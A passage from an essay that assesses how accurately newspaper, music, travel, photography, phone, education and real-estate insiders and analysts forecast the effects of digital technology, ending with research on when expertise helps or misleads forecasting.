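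*The Boston Globe* made a clearer mistake. According to Newsosaur (2014), a blog about the newspaper business, the paper's managers declined to invest in the job site Monster.com because they didn't want cheap web advertisements to compete with their expensive printed ones. Keeping their own prices high made sense, since print classifieds would earn good money for another decade. But Monster was going to compete with the *Globe* whether or not the *Globe* owned part of it, and a stake would have made money if web advertisements took business from print, as the managers feared.

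Newspaper insiders were best at forecasting the technology. They got the business model wrong, and many also got the timing wrong because the old model held up for so long. Internet News' *Newspaper Study Finds People Like, Ah, Newspaper Sites* (1998) reports a February 1998 survey from the trade association in which consumers preferred newspaper sites to other sites for classifieds. Consumers may well have had that preference until someone offered classifieds for free.

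### Record companies expected to sell downloads

Record companies also knew early that music would be distributed online. In June 1994 Geffen Records released an Aerosmith song through the online service CompuServe, though a fan with an ordinary modem needed an hour or more to download it. That November, Sara John of the British record companies' trade body told the *Financial Times* there was "no doubt" that digital delivery would become a major part of the music market at some stage, and that it could happen very quickly. Her prediction, which is included in Book and Frontani's collection, was correct.

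The record companies expected to control how music moved online. In December 1998 their trade body, the Recording Industry Association of America, and its partners announced a system of protected music files. They wanted shops to be selling portable players that followed their rules by Christmas 1999. By then, millions of people had unprotected MP3 files, and a student had released Napster, a program for copying them from strangers' computers. In 2000 the organisers invited the public to try to break their protection, and a team led by Edward Felten at Princeton soon broke most of it. The organisers suspended the project in 2001.

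The industry made a more accurate forecast in court. The record companies sued Napster in December 1999, arguing that free copying would reduce CD sales and make it harder for them to start selling downloads. Napster's main expert witness on this point, the marketing professor Peter Fader, argued that copying stimulated sales. The companies had an incentive to exaggerate, but sales did fall. Economists still disagree about how much of the fall copying caused. Most studies found a substantial effect, though one prominent study found almost none.

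Industry analysts again made reasonable forecasts for the first few years. In 1999 Jupiter predicted that Americans would spend only about $147 million on downloads in 2003, and spending passed that figure in 2004. In 2000 Forrester Research said record companies would lose $3.1 billion by 2005, and that neither lawsuits nor digital locks would stop the copying. American recorded music sales fell by about $2 billion in those five years.

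As with newspapers, the worst came afterwards:

| Year | US recorded music revenue | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $14.6 billion | CDs |
| 2005 | $12.3 billion | CDs |
| 2015 | $6.7 billion | Downloads and streaming |
| 2024 | $17.7 billion | Streaming |

The record companies' largest error was about what people would pay for. A CD sold for about $15 even if the buyer wanted only one song. In 2000 Sony began selling single songs online for $2.49 or more. In late 2001 the major companies opened subscription services that limited what customers could do with the music, and each service lacked the songs of some major companies. In 2003 Apple persuaded all the major companies to sell songs for 99 cents. That suited customers better, but someone who used to buy an album might now buy only two songs from it.

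Some people in the music business predicted the change more accurately. Jim Griffin, who ran Geffen's technology department until 1998, argued that listeners would pay a flat fee for access to everything. In 2002 David Bowie told *The New York Times* that music would become like running water or electricity, and advised musicians to prepare for a lot of touring. Both descriptions fit the streaming services that took over in the 2010s. But Bowie was also confident in that interview that copyright would no longer exist in ten years. It still exists, and it is why record companies get paid each time someone streams a song.

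The record business partly recovered, so anyone who concluded in 2010 that the internet had destroyed it was also wrong. By 2024 its revenue was above the old peak in cash terms, although still about a third below it after inflation. Record companies could recover because they owned the songs, which streaming services needed. Newspapers had no similar control over the used cars in their classifieds, and sellers could advertise them elsewhere.

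### Travel agents lost their commissions first

In a February 1995 *Newsweek* article, the astronomer Clifford Stoll mocked the idea that people would order airline tickets over the network. He said the internet had no trustworthy way to send money and no salespeople. This was a fair description at the time, but Microsoft's Expedia and its rival Travelocity both opened in 1996.

Travel agents left fewer dated forecasts than editors did, so the evidence about them is thinner. In the late 1990s their trade association used the slogan "Without a travel agent, you're on your own." Although this was an advertisement, it reflected a real belief that travellers would keep needing help with fares and schedules. Agents had some evidence for that belief. Home computer users had been able to book flights through American Airlines' reservation system since 1985, but few did, and in the mid-1990s agents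 still sold around 80% of US airline tickets.

Official forecasters were too optimistic about travel agent employment. In 1993 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics ranked the occupation among the country's fastest-growing and projected that it would grow from 115,000 jobs in 1992 to 191,000 in 2005. The actual number in 2005 was about 100,000. The projection was about 90% too high, while a forecast of no change would have been about 15% too high.

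The Bureau was right that people would travel more. American airlines carried about a third more passengers in 2005 than in 1995. But it overestimated the share of travelers who would book through an agent. Its career guide for 2000–01 expected travel agents' jobs to grow about as fast as the average occupation through 2008, but they fell by roughly a quarter. The guide made this forecast even though it discussed online booking and airlines' cuts to commissions.

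The commission cuts mattered because airlines paid most of a travel agent's income. An agent usually earned 10% of the fare. In February 1995 Delta capped this at $50 for a domestic return ticket, and other large airlines followed, so an agent who sold an $800 ticket got $50 instead of $80. Airlines then lowered the rate in several steps, and in 2002 the largest stopped paying a standard commission in the United States. The first cap came before the big travel websites opened, so the web can't have been the only cause. But cutting commissions became less risky for airlines once customers had another way to book.

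The agents' association saw this danger clearly. It backed lawsuits against the airlines over the commission caps, and later objected to Orbitz, a booking site owned by five airlines. It misjudged how long airlines would keep paying agents more than it misjudged the technology. Agents had few good responses, because a single agency could neither make an airline pay commissions nor build a rival to Expedia.

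Most travel agents who survived began charging customers a fee, or moved into cruises, business travel and complicated trips, where commissions remained or advice was worth paying for. The slogan was true of those customers, but they supported fewer than 70,000 agents in 2023, about half as many as in the late 1990s.

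## Did device makers and their analysts foresee digital cameras and smartphones?

People at Kodak left many dated forecasts about digital photography, unlike travel agents, who left few about the internet. Some Kodak staff expected digital cameras to threaten film more than twenty years before they did, and their forecasts were more often too early than too late. Yet Kodak, which dominated amateur photography for about a century, went bankrupt in January 2012 and became the standard example of a company surprised by a new technology.

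### Kodak's forecasts about film

In 1975 Steve Sasson, an electrical engineer at Kodak, finished a prototype of the first portable digital camera. Its pictures had only 10,000 pixels. The next year he described a possible future version that would be small, take colour pictures in very low light, store them on a removable memory, and let people send them over ordinary communication lines. *Kodak’s Surprisingly Long Journey*, a draft history of the company's digital efforts, quotes his description, which fits the cameras of about 2000 well.

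Sasson also thought digital photography would challenge film in 15–20 years, according to BGR's *The Invention Of Digital Cameras Was Almost Buried At Kodak*. A simple trend in pixel counts gives the same answer. Vinokurova and Kapoor (2025), in *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise*, estimate that a typical film camera of the 1980s took pictures as good as those of a digital camera with more than 2 million pixels. That is 200 times as many as Sasson's prototype had, or about 7.6 doublings. If the number of pixels doubles every two to two and a half years, this takes 15 to 19 years.

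The sensors improved faster than that. Kodak built one with 1.4 million pixels in 1986. But the DCS, a digital camera Kodak began selling to professional photographers in 1991, cost at least $20,000, while most film cameras in use cost under $50. Sasson was about right about what the technology could do, but he expected people to adopt it sooner than they did.

Kodak's best-known forecast came from its market researchers. In August 1981, Sony showed a prototype of the Mavica, an electronic camera that displayed its pictures on a television. Around that time, one of the largest retailers that developed Kodak film asked Vince Barabba, Kodak's head of market intelligence, whether to worry about digital photography. With the chief executive's support, Barabba's team compared the two technologies and estimated how quickly people would adopt the new one. They considered equipment prices, picture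 quality, and whether cameras, screens and printers would work together. According to *How Kodak Failed* (2018), they concluded that digital photography could replace Kodak's film business, but that the company had roughly ten years to prepare.

Barabba correctly predicted that digital cameras could replace film and that film would be safe for the next ten years. Kodak ended up having about twenty years, since its film sales did not start to fall until 2001. This account comes from Barabba's recollections, published some thirty years after the study, and people tend to remember their good forecasts better than their bad ones.

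Kodak made an even better forecast in 1978. According to *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2022), the company predicted internally that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s, which it did. Vinokurova and Kapoor interviewed 27 former Kodak managers and scientists and asked them for documents, so the surviving forecasts may be the ones the forecasters were proud of.

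Here are the forecasts with dates, including some that people in the industry made after digital cameras were on sale:

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sasson, 1975 | Digital challenges film in 1990–1995 | Digital cameras outsold film cameras from 2002 |
| Kodak's internal forecasts, 1978 | Digital replaces film in the 2000s | It did |
| Barabba, 1981 | About ten years to prepare | Film sales began to fall after twenty |
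| Kodak and four Japanese partners, about 1996 | Eight million cameras for a new type of film sold in 1997 | Under four million |
| George Fisher, Kodak's chief executive, mid-1990s | Kodak's digital business breaks even in 1997 | It lost $440 million that year and broke even in 2003 |
| Gary DiCamillo, Polaroid's chief executive, 1997 | Nothing major in consumer digital photography for two years, and maybe not by 2000 | World sales first passed a million cameras in 1999 |

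Kodak's board had hired Fisher, a photography outsider, from the electronics company Motorola in 1993. He later said, "We thought that digital would come fast." But buyers waited because digital cameras were expensive, used up batteries quickly and took poor pictures. Many people also had no computer to view their pictures on, and a colour inkjet printer could take ten minutes to print one page. An electronics expert could expect each of these problems to go away, but digital cameras would appeal to ordinary families only after most of the problems were gone.

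DiCamillo judged the timing better, and was also right to doubt that digital photography would be profitable. He said, "I think there's revenue there, but I am not sure about profit." Kodak's managers had the same worry. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* describes how hard colour film was to make. Factories put as many as 24 layers of chemicals on a plastic sheet moving at 300 feet per minute, and cut and packed it in the dark. Only two other companies could do this well enough to challenge Kodak seriously, whereas dozens could make a digital camera, and they competed on price.

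Insiders at Polaroid and Kodak foresaw digital photography and roughly when it would arrive. They also foresaw that it would earn their companies less than film. This didn't save either company. Polaroid went bankrupt in 2001. Kodak led the American market for digital cameras in 2004 and 2005, but its profits from them were too small to replace those from film.

### What analysts wrote about Kodak

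Analysts at banks and brokers advise investors to buy, hold or sell a company's shares. Mary Benner, a management researcher then at the Wharton School, wanted to know how analysts react when a new technology threatens an established company. She read and coded 814 reports on Kodak and Polaroid, 8,166 pages in all, that analysts at five firms had written between 1990 and 2001. INFORMS's *Securities Analysts’ Reports Slow Adoption of New Technology* (2010), a summary from the journal's publisher, gives her counts for 1990–1996:

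| Kodak product | What it was | Mentions by analysts |
|---|---|---|
| APS (Advanced Photo System) | Smaller film in a drop-in cartridge, with some digital features | 144 |
| Photo CD | Pictures taken on film, then scanned onto a disc | 38 |
| DCS 100 | Digital camera for professionals | 0 |

A search of news databases for the same years found 493 stories about Kodak's new digital products. When analysts raised their rating of Kodak to "buy" or "strong buy", they consistently cited film's performance as the reason. They began to acknowledge the importance of digital photography only in the last year of the study.

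Benner found the same pattern in telephones. Between 2002 and 2005, new companies such as Vonage offered cheap calls over the internet, and the established telephone companies responded with internet services of their own. Benner coded 420 reports from two banks on four of the established companies, Verizon, Qwest, SBC and BellSouth. The analysts mentioned the companies' applications for permission to sell ordinary long-distance calls nearly 800 times but ignored their new internet services, which had received hundreds of press articles. *Securities Analysts and Incumbent Response to Radical Technological Change* concludes that analysts were more attentive to, and more positive about, strategies that extended the old technology than those that used the new one.

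These counts are good evidence about attention, but they don't measure how accurate the analysts' forecasts were. Kodak sold 974 DCS cameras between 1991 and 1994. Even at $25,000 each, they would have brought in about $6 million a year, or 0.03% of Kodak's annual sales of around $19 billion. An analyst estimating next year's profit could sensibly leave them out. The press figure is also not directly comparable with the analysts' figure, because it covers all of Kodak's new digital products and draws on far more publications than five firms' reports. A journalist who wrote about a remarkable new camera was not necessarily forecasting that people would buy it.

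Judging the analysts' accuracy would require comparing their ratings and profit estimates with what happened. Kodak's share price roughly doubled between the early 1990s and early 1997, so anyone who recommended the stock for its film business in 1992 gave good advice for five years. By the end of 2001 the price had fallen by about two thirds. Benner reports that the analysts' optimism about film-based products was mostly misplaced. APS is a clear example, though Kodak and its partners were wrong about it too.

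Some analysts criticized Kodak's digital spending. Vinokurova and Kapoor quote Ty Govatos of the broker Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette, who called it a "10-year panic in electronic photography" that was costing Kodak $200–400 million a year. Kodak's digital business kept losing money until 2003, so Govatos fairly described the returns an investor could expect for many years, but his view would have been a poor guide to whether Kodak should learn to make digital cameras.

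The telephone case is ambiguous for another reason. American households gave up their traditional landlines over the next two decades, but many switched to mobile phones, and Verizon, SBC and BellSouth owned large stakes in mobile networks. An analyst who ignored internet calls in 2003 missed a change in how people made calls but may still have valued Verizon correctly.

### Analysts can influence what they forecast

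Investors seem to have paid as little attention as the analysts did. Benner (2008), in *Financial market reactions following technological discontinuities*, found that the new technologies had little effect on analysts' recommendations or share prices for several years. Investors don't always react slowly, since British gas shares fell within days of Edison's announcement in 1878. But Edison was a celebrity who claimed to have solved the whole problem of electric lighting at once, while digital cameras improved slightly every year.

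Analysts' ratings can also affect how much a company invests. In *Offsetting Illegitimacy*, Benner and Ranganathan studied photography, telephone and newspaper companies between 2000 and 2007, with food companies as a comparison. Companies facing a new technology cut their investment in the year after analysts downgraded them, and the effect was stronger than for other companies. Those that kept investing despite poor ratings were more likely to announce share buybacks, which usually raise the share price.

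The researchers controlled for sales, earnings, cash and debt, but analysts may have noticed other problems that would have made managers cut spending anyway. If the effect is real, it makes the analysts' forecasts harder to score. If an analyst predicts that a telephone company will fail with internet services, and the company spends less on them because of the poor rating, the prediction is more likely to come true even if the analyst didn't understand the technology.

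Some managers resisted analysts. In October 2004, when an analyst asked about Verizon's rising investment, chief executive Ivan Seidenberg replied that "our Company cannot be afraid of you".

Analysts' ratings also depend on who owns the shares. Benner and Ranganathan (2013), in *Divergent Reactions to Convergent Strategies*, followed nine telephone and cable television companies from 2001 to 2008. Both kinds had begun to sell the same package of telephone, television and internet service, but analysts were consistently more positive about the cable companies, even after the study adjusted for differences in performance and capabilities. Investors who wanted growth tended to own cable shares, while those who wanted steady profits and disliked heavy spending tended to own telephone shares. The gap in ratings narrowed as investors moved their money to companies that suited them.

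In *Measuring up*, Benner and Ranganathan found a similar shift in analysts' reports and transcripts of their calls with telephone companies. Analysts at first pressed the companies to reverse changes that conflicted with the usual measures of income, and only later started to revise the measures. A "sell" rating on a telephone company in 2003 therefore partly reflected what its shareholders wanted, and it would be a mistake to read it as a forecast that internet calls would fail.

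### The forecast of 900,000 mobile phones

According to a well-known story, the consultancy McKinsey told AT&T in 1980 that the United States would have only 900,000 mobile phones by 2000. The actual number was about 109 million, so the forecast would have been too low by a factor of about 120.

Most later versions seem to go back to an October 1999 article in *The Economist*. It dates the study to the early 1980s and says the figure was for the whole world, which would make it too low by a factor of about 800. According to the article, McKinsey had noted that the phones were heavy, their batteries ran out quickly and calls were expensive, and AT&T then left the market. Neither company has published the study, so nobody can check which country it covered, what price it assumed or whether 900,000 was its main estimate. AT&T had another reason to leave, because the government broke up the company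 in 1984 and its mobile licences went to the new regional telephone companies.

AT&T paid more than $11 billion for a mobile phone company in 1994, so it had probably underestimated the market. But the number is too uncertain to score.

### What phone makers said about the iPhone

The remarks that phone executives made about the iPhone are much better documented. Apple announced it in January 2007 and began selling it that June. Google announced Android, software that any phone maker could use for free, in November. The table shows the share of smartphones sold worldwide that ran each company's software, using rounded figures from the research firm Gartner:

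| Software | 2007 | 2009 | 2012 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbian (mostly Nokia) | 64% | 47% | 4% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 12% | 9% | 3% | 2% |
| BlackBerry | 10% | 20% | 5% | under 1% |
| Palm | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Apple | 3% | 14% | 19% | 16% |
| Android | 0% | 4% | 66% | 82% |

In November 2006, when Apple's phone was still a rumour, a journalist asked Ed Colligan, the chief executive of Palm, about it. Colligan said that Palm had struggled for years to make a decent phone and that computer makers were "not going to just walk in". He had reasons for doubt, since he knew how hard the work was and a phone that Motorola had made with Apple's music software in 2005 had sold poorly. But Apple had already been developing its own phone for about two years. In 2007 Palm hired Jon Rubinstein, who had run Apple's iPod division, and in 2009 it released a well-reviewed touchscreen phone. The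 phone came too late, and Hewlett-Packard bought Palm in 2010 and closed its phone business a year later.

Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive, told *USA Today* in April 2007 that there was "no chance" of the iPhone getting any significant market share. People who quote this usually omit that he was talking about all 1.3 billion phones sold in a year, not just smartphones, and guessed that Apple might get 2% or 3% of them. Apple's own public target was lower, at 1% in 2008. Apple reached 2% in 2009 and 3% in 2010, so Ballmer's guess was about right for three years, but by 2015 Apple had 12%.

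Ballmer's forecast for Microsoft was much worse. He said he would rather have its software in 60%, 70% or 80% of phones, but its share never came close to that. He also thought $500 was too much for a phone. Apple cut the price by $200 within three months of the launch, and in 2008 American customers could get a new model for $199 with a two-year contract. In 2016 Ballmer said he had not foreseen that phone companies would build the cost of an iPhone into the monthly bill. He had misjudged how people would pay, as record companies had with albums.

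In February 2007, Jim Balsillie, who ran BlackBerry maker Research In Motion with its founder, Mike Lazaridis, told Reuters that the iPhone was one more entrant in a busy market and that calling it a sea change for BlackBerry would be overstating it. The company's annual sales then grew from $3 billion to almost $20 billion in four years. Most of its customers wrote a lot of email for work, and they liked the BlackBerry's keyboard, security and long battery life. The company's shares also rose a lot after Apple announced the iPhone, before they collapsed.

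Lazaridis, an engineer, was more worried in private. According to *Losing the Signal*, a 2015 history of the company by Jacquie McNish and Sean Silcoff, he told Balsillie that Apple's people were "really, really good" and that this was different. He had noticed that the iPhone had a full web browser, which phone companies had not allowed on the BlackBerry because it would use too much network capacity. Balsillie answered that they would be fine. As with William Orton and the telephone, the public remark was a poor guide to what the company's leaders thought.

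Nokia, the world's largest phone maker, sold 437 million phones in 2007, while Apple sold fewer than four million. In January of that year, Nokia's chief executive, Olli-Pekka Kallasvuo, said that nothing Apple had shown required Nokia to change its thinking about software or its business. But Nokia did expect phones to become small computers for maps, music and the internet. In October 2007 it agreed to buy the digital map company Navteq for $8.1 billion, and in June 2008 it offered to buy the rest of Symbian so that it could give the software away, as Google was doing with Android.

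These were good guesses about what people would do with phones, but Nokia misjudged how important it would be for software to work well on a touchscreen and to attract outside developers. It released its first mass-market touchscreen phone in late 2008 and sold its phone business to Microsoft in 2014.

John Forsyth, Symbian's head of strategy, made a similar mistake about Android. In November 2007 he told the BBC that new phone projects based on Linux, the free software underneath Android, kept coming round like the common cold. There had been several that year, and most failed. He also said that Google had little experience of the dull work of helping phone makers release phones. A year later Android had less than 1% of the market, but by the end of 2010 it was outselling Symbian.

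Like other famous bad predictions, these remarks can't show how often phone executives are wrong. In most of them, though, the speaker described his own customers and competitors accurately, and his forecast held for one to four years.

### Market research forecasts of the 2015 market

Market research firms publish numbers with dates, so their forecasts are easier to score. In March and April 2011, IDC and Gartner each forecast which software would run the world's smartphones in 2015:

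| Software | Actual share in 2010 | IDC forecast for 2015 | Gartner forecast for 2015 | Actual share in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 23% | 45% | 49% | 82% |
| Apple | 16% | 15% | 17% | 16% |
| Microsoft | 4% | 21% | 20% | 2% |
| BlackBerry | 16% | 14% | 11% | under 1% |
| Symbian | 38% | under 1% | under 1% | 0% |
| Others | 4% | 5% | 3% | under 1% |

One way to score these forecasts is to add up the market share each gave to the wrong companies. IDC misplaced about 37% of the market and Gartner about 33%. Both did much better than a forecast of no change from 2010, which would have misplaced 59%. They were right that Symbian would disappear, and almost exactly right about Apple. Extending the trend in a straight line would not have produced a usable forecast, because Android's share rose by 19 percentage points in 2010 and at that rate would have passed 100% in 2015.

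The largest errors, in the forecasts for Android and Microsoft, had the same cause. In February 2011 Nokia announced that it would replace Symbian with Microsoft's software. Both forecasting firms assumed that many of Nokia's customers would stay with Nokia and so move to Microsoft, but most bought Android phones. Gartner said at the time that it had raised its Microsoft forecast only because of the Nokia agreement. Its previous forecast, from September 2010, had put Microsoft's 2014 market share at 4%, and the actual share was about 3%.

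The Nokia news, the most important in the industry that winter, helped Gartner see that Symbian was finished but made its forecast for Microsoft worse. If Gartner had left Microsoft at 4% and given the difference to Android, it would have misplaced about 17% of the market instead of 33%. Its earlier forecast was no better overall, because it gave Symbian and Android 30% each for 2014.

Both firms also underestimated how many smartphones people would buy. Gartner expected sales of 1.1 billion in 2015, but the actual number was about 1.4 billion. Sales had grown from 172 million in 2009 to 297 million in 2010. If they had kept growing by 125 million a year, they would have reached 922 million in 2015. At 72% a year, they would have reached almost 4.5 billion. Gartner's forecast was closer than either projection. IDC's June 2011 forecast of 982 million was only slightly closer than the projection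 of 922 million.

The two firms' forecasts were respectable for a market that changed so quickly, but they amount to a single test because both firms were reacting to the same news. The forecasts would have been little use to a company deciding in 2011 whether to write apps for BlackBerry and Microsoft phones. The firms expected those platforms to have a combined share of about a third of the market, but the platforms ended up with about 2%.

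### Cameras, maps and taxis

Smartphones also changed industries other than phone making. Camera makers had just finished switching from film to digital when phones began to replace their cameras. Worldwide shipments of digital cameras peaked at about 121 million in 2010 and had fallen below 8 million by 2023.

Kodak made an expensive and mistaken bet on printing. In 2005 it chose Antonio Perez, formerly of Hewlett-Packard, as chief executive, and in 2007 it began selling home inkjet printers. People were taking more pictures every year, and the industry expected them to print more as well. Two Lehman Brothers analysts had also thought Kodak needed inkjet technology, because ink was one of the few products almost as profitable as film. DiCamillo had said in 1997 that the digital business would fail without prints. The number of pictures did grow enormously, but as Vinokurova and Kapoor point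 out, smartphone users could share pictures on their screens and had less reason to print them.

Phone makers also overstated their case. In April 2010 Anssi Vanjoki, a Nokia executive, said that camera phones would soon make heavy cameras with interchangeable lenses unnecessary. Sales of those cameras rose by more than half in the next two years, then fell to about six million in 2023, less than half the 2010 level. Phones replaced cheap compact cameras much more completely. In January 2019, when sales of cameras with interchangeable lenses had already been falling for six years, Canon's chief executive, Fujio Mitarai, predicted that the market for them would shrink by about half within two years, to five or six million a year. It did, partly because of the pandemic.

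Makers of car navigation devices saw that people would want maps on their phones. Garmin announced its own phone in January 2008, and its rival TomTom began selling an iPhone app in August 2009 for about $100. That October, Google announced free spoken directions for Android phones, and in one day TomTom's shares fell by about a fifth and Garmin's by about a sixth. Both firms had expected navigation to move to phones but had assumed that drivers would still pay for it, much as newspaper publishers had assumed that people would pay for classified advertisements online. Garmin recovered by selling sports watches and equipment for boats and aircraft.

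Taxi operators left few written forecasts, but in New York they had to buy a licence, called a medallion, whose price reflects what buyers expected to earn. At an auction in late 2013, buyers paid more than $1 million for each medallion, although Uber had been operating in the city for over two years. By 2018 some medallions sold for less than $200,000. The price is an imperfect measure of expectations, because *The New York Times* reported in 2019 that lenders had encouraged drivers to borrow far more than they could repay. Buyers in 2013 could also see that yellow taxis were still carrying almost as many passengers as before. Medallions were valuable because the city limited the number of taxis, so owners had less reason to worry about phones themselves than about whether that limit would apply to cars ordered by phone.

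## When does knowing a field help a forecast, and when does it mislead?

Phone executives and newspaper publishers lost heavily by doubting newcomers, but practitioners have sometimes been right to doubt outsiders' bold forecasts. Educators doubted such forecasts about film in 1913, universities doubted them about free online courses in 2012, and estate agents doubted them about the web. These cases stand out because the doubters were right, so they can't show how often practitioners are right, but they suggest which parts of a forecast practical experience helps with.

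### Film in the classroom

In July 1913 Thomas Edison told the *New York Dramatic Mirror* that books "will soon be obsolete in the public schools" and that the school system would change completely within ten years. Muninn's blog post *Thomas Edison's Education Predictions* (2025) traces this and several similar claims to their original sources. Edison built film technology himself and had a small projector to sell. He planned to rent films to schools for eight dollars a week and had a list of about 4,000 subjects to film.

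That September, the magazine *Survey* printed the opinions of educators and others who had watched the films at his laboratory. According to *John Collier, Thomas Edison and the Educational Promotion of Moving Pictures* (Keeler, 2012), most liked what they saw but thought of film as an addition to ordinary teaching. The philosopher John Dewey worried that it would hold back hands-on lessons. Henry Goddard, of the Vineland Training School, feared that lazy teachers would show films to avoid planning lessons. Dewey and Goddard were judging what would be good for children rather than predicting what schools would do, but the majority's view of film as a supplement turned out to be right.

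By 1925 Edison admitted that film had become mainly a medium for entertainment rather than teaching. He said he had lost interest when educators failed to respond, but he still predicted that textbooks would cease to be the main way of teaching within ten years. Even The Educational Screen, a magazine that promoted film in schools, called his earlier claim a "pompous absurdity". *A Report to educators on teaching films survey* (1948) found that there were still too few films teachers respected.

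In *Teachers and Machines*, Cuban (1986) argues that textbooks and chalkboards are simple and flexible enough to work in a real classroom, and that teachers adopt a machine when it helps with something they have already decided to do. Early studies of television in schools mostly found that pupils learned about as much from it as from ordinary lessons, so teachers had little reason to rearrange the day around broadcasts.

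Video is now common in lessons, and many textbooks have moved to screens. But textbooks have survived, and in 2023 Sweden's government set aside money for printed ones after reading scores fell.

### Free online courses

In 2012 Sebastian Thrun, a Stanford professor and co-founder of the online education company Udacity, imagined that in fifty years only ten institutions in the world would deliver higher education. Hack Education (2013) quotes this forecast, in which he also imagined job applicants boasting of their Udacity degrees within ten years. Thrun was thinking of massive open online courses (MOOCs), which anyone could take for free. Stanford's president, John Hennessy, said "There's a tsunami coming", though Inside Higher Ed (2015) points out that he was not talking only about MOOCs.

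*Grade Change* (Allen and Seaman, 2014) drew on answers from more than 2,800 American colleges. In 2012, 28% of chief academic officers thought MOOCs were a sustainable way to offer courses. This fell to 23% in 2013. In 2014 it was about 16% (EdSurge, *Only 16.3% See MOOCs as Sustainable, Finds Babson Survey*, 2015). The share who thought MOOCs were not sustainable rose from 26% in 2012 to 51% in 2014 (Conversable Economist, 2015).

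So nearly half the officers took neither side in 2012, when a forecast would have been most useful. By late 2013 Thrun was calling Udacity's own courses a lousy product, so doubting them in 2014 took little foresight. But only 5% of colleges had a MOOC in 2013, and the most common reason for offering or planning one was to make the college more visible.

In *The MOOC Pivot*, Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente (2019) studied the courses that Harvard and MIT put online. Their data covered 5.6 million learners from 2012 to 2018, according to Times Higher Education's *Online university courses for the masses fail to materialise*. More than half of those who registered for a course never opened it, and most learners did not come back after their first year. Providers turned to paid professional degrees. In 2024, the consultancy Accenture bought Udacity, and the company that had bought Harvard and MIT's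 platform went bankrupt. Thrun's fifty-year forecast runs until 2062, but the United States alone has nearly 4,000 colleges and universities.

The same officers did much worse on a question about their own online courses. In 2013, 90% thought it likely or very likely that a majority of students would be taking at least one online course within five years. In the autumn of 2018, about 35% of students were. The share passed half in 2020, when the pandemic closed campuses, and has stayed slightly above half since. Part of the error came from the survey, which put the share in 2012 at about a third, when the government's count was about a quarter. Both of the officers' opinions also suited their employers, which could lose students to free courses but charged tuition for their own.

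### Estate agents and the web

Many people who expected the web to replace travel agents expected it to replace estate agents too, since buyers could search for houses themselves. As late as 2013, the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated a 97% probability that computers could take over the job of an American real estate broker, perhaps within a decade or two.

Real estate agents argued that people who buy a house about once every ten years want help with the price, the negotiations and the paperwork. According to surveys by the American agents' own association, the share of buyers who used an agent rose from 69% in 2001 to 88% in 2024. Buyers started to search online, but most then called an agent.

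American real estate agents had some protection that travel agents lacked. They controlled the databases of houses for sale, and the seller normally paid both sides' agents, so a buyer had little to gain by going without one. In 2023 a Missouri jury found that the industry's commission rules were an illegal conspiracy that kept fees high. The National Association of Realtors agreed to pay $418 million and changed its rules in August 2024. A year later, buyers' agents were still earning about 2.4% of a house's price, almost the same as before.

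Britain is a better test than America of what customers wanted, because sellers there pay a single agent and online agents could advertise on the same websites as traditional ones. The online agent Purplebricks charged a fixed fee that was often far below a traditional agent's commission. Investors valued it at more than £1 billion in 2017, but its owners sold the business for £1 in 2023. British sellers mostly stayed with traditional agents, even though no American-style rules kept them there.

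### Experience teaches some things better than others

In a 2009 paper, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about experts, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to give reliable signs of what will happen next, and the expert must have had long practice with feedback on earlier judgements. Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions, and some could spot a dangerous infection before the blood tests did. People who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts do not meet both conditions.

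A teacher sees within minutes whether a lesson is holding the class's attention. Doing this thousands of times is good preparation for judging whether a silent film can replace a textbook next year. But a teacher has little chance to practise predicting what schools will be like in twenty years, and a gas engineer might live through only one change of technology in a career. Kahneman and Klein pointed out that professionals can be expert at some parts of their job and not at others, and may feel just as confident about both.

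Their paper is about quick intuitive judgements, so it applies less well to formal studies such as Barabba's at Kodak.

Knowledge of an existing design can mislead engineers about a new one, as Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark described in 1990 after studying the companies that made machines for printing circuit patterns onto silicon. In the older machines, a patterned mask touched the silicon. A newer type left a tiny gap between the mask and the silicon, which protected the mask but made accuracy depend on how all the parts worked together. Kasper Instruments, a leading maker of the older type, added a gap to its existing design. When customers complained, its engineers blamed the customers' handling, which had usually caused the trouble with the older machines. They also examined Canon's more successful machine and decided it was a copy of their own. Kasper had left the business by the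 early 1980s.

Kasper's engineers understood every part of the new machine but didn't notice that the connections between the parts had changed. Factory engineers made a similar mistake when they replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts. Henderson and Clark chose an industry whose leaders kept losing their position, so their study can't show how common this mistake is. The study is also less relevant to people such as teachers, who use a product but don't design it.

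The management researcher Erik Dane argued in 2010 that experts struggle when the rules of their field change because their ideas about it have become so stable. His article is theoretical, and most of the evidence behind it comes from games. In a 1989 experiment by Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg, changing the rule for which player starts each round of bridge hurt expert players more than beginners.

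Merim Bilalić and colleagues gave chess players a position with two winning sequences, one well known and one shorter but less familiar. Strong players often missed the shorter win. They said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the familiar win. The very best players did find the shorter win, so more expertise does not always mean more rigid thinking. Dane also expected experts to stay more flexible if they work in fast-changing fields or spend time on other subjects.

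Having money or a reputation at stake in the outcome can affect what people believe as well as what they say in public. In 1999 Roni Michaely and Kent Womack found that newly listed shares did worse in the year after a recommendation if the analyst worked for the bank that had sold the shares to the public than if the analyst worked elsewhere. In Tichy's surveys, top experts in business were more optimistic than those at universities.

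However, a forecaster's financial interest is a poor guide to whether the forecast will be wrong. Edison had films to sell and was wrong about textbooks, but estate agents had just as strong a motive and were right about their customers. A listener who knows about such an interest should look for other evidence rather than assume the opposite of the forecast.

### Christensen on listening to customers

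Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, developed the best-known explanation of why good companies miss new technologies, starting with disk drives. In the mid-1980s Seagate, which made 5.25-inch drives for desktop computers, had working prototypes of a 3.5-inch drive. It held back because its main customers wanted more storage rather than a smaller drive, and a new company, Conner Peripherals, took the lead with drives for portable computers. In Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation, established companies improve their products faster than most customers need. A cheaper, simpler product then wins over customers these companies care less about, and improves until it takes the main market.

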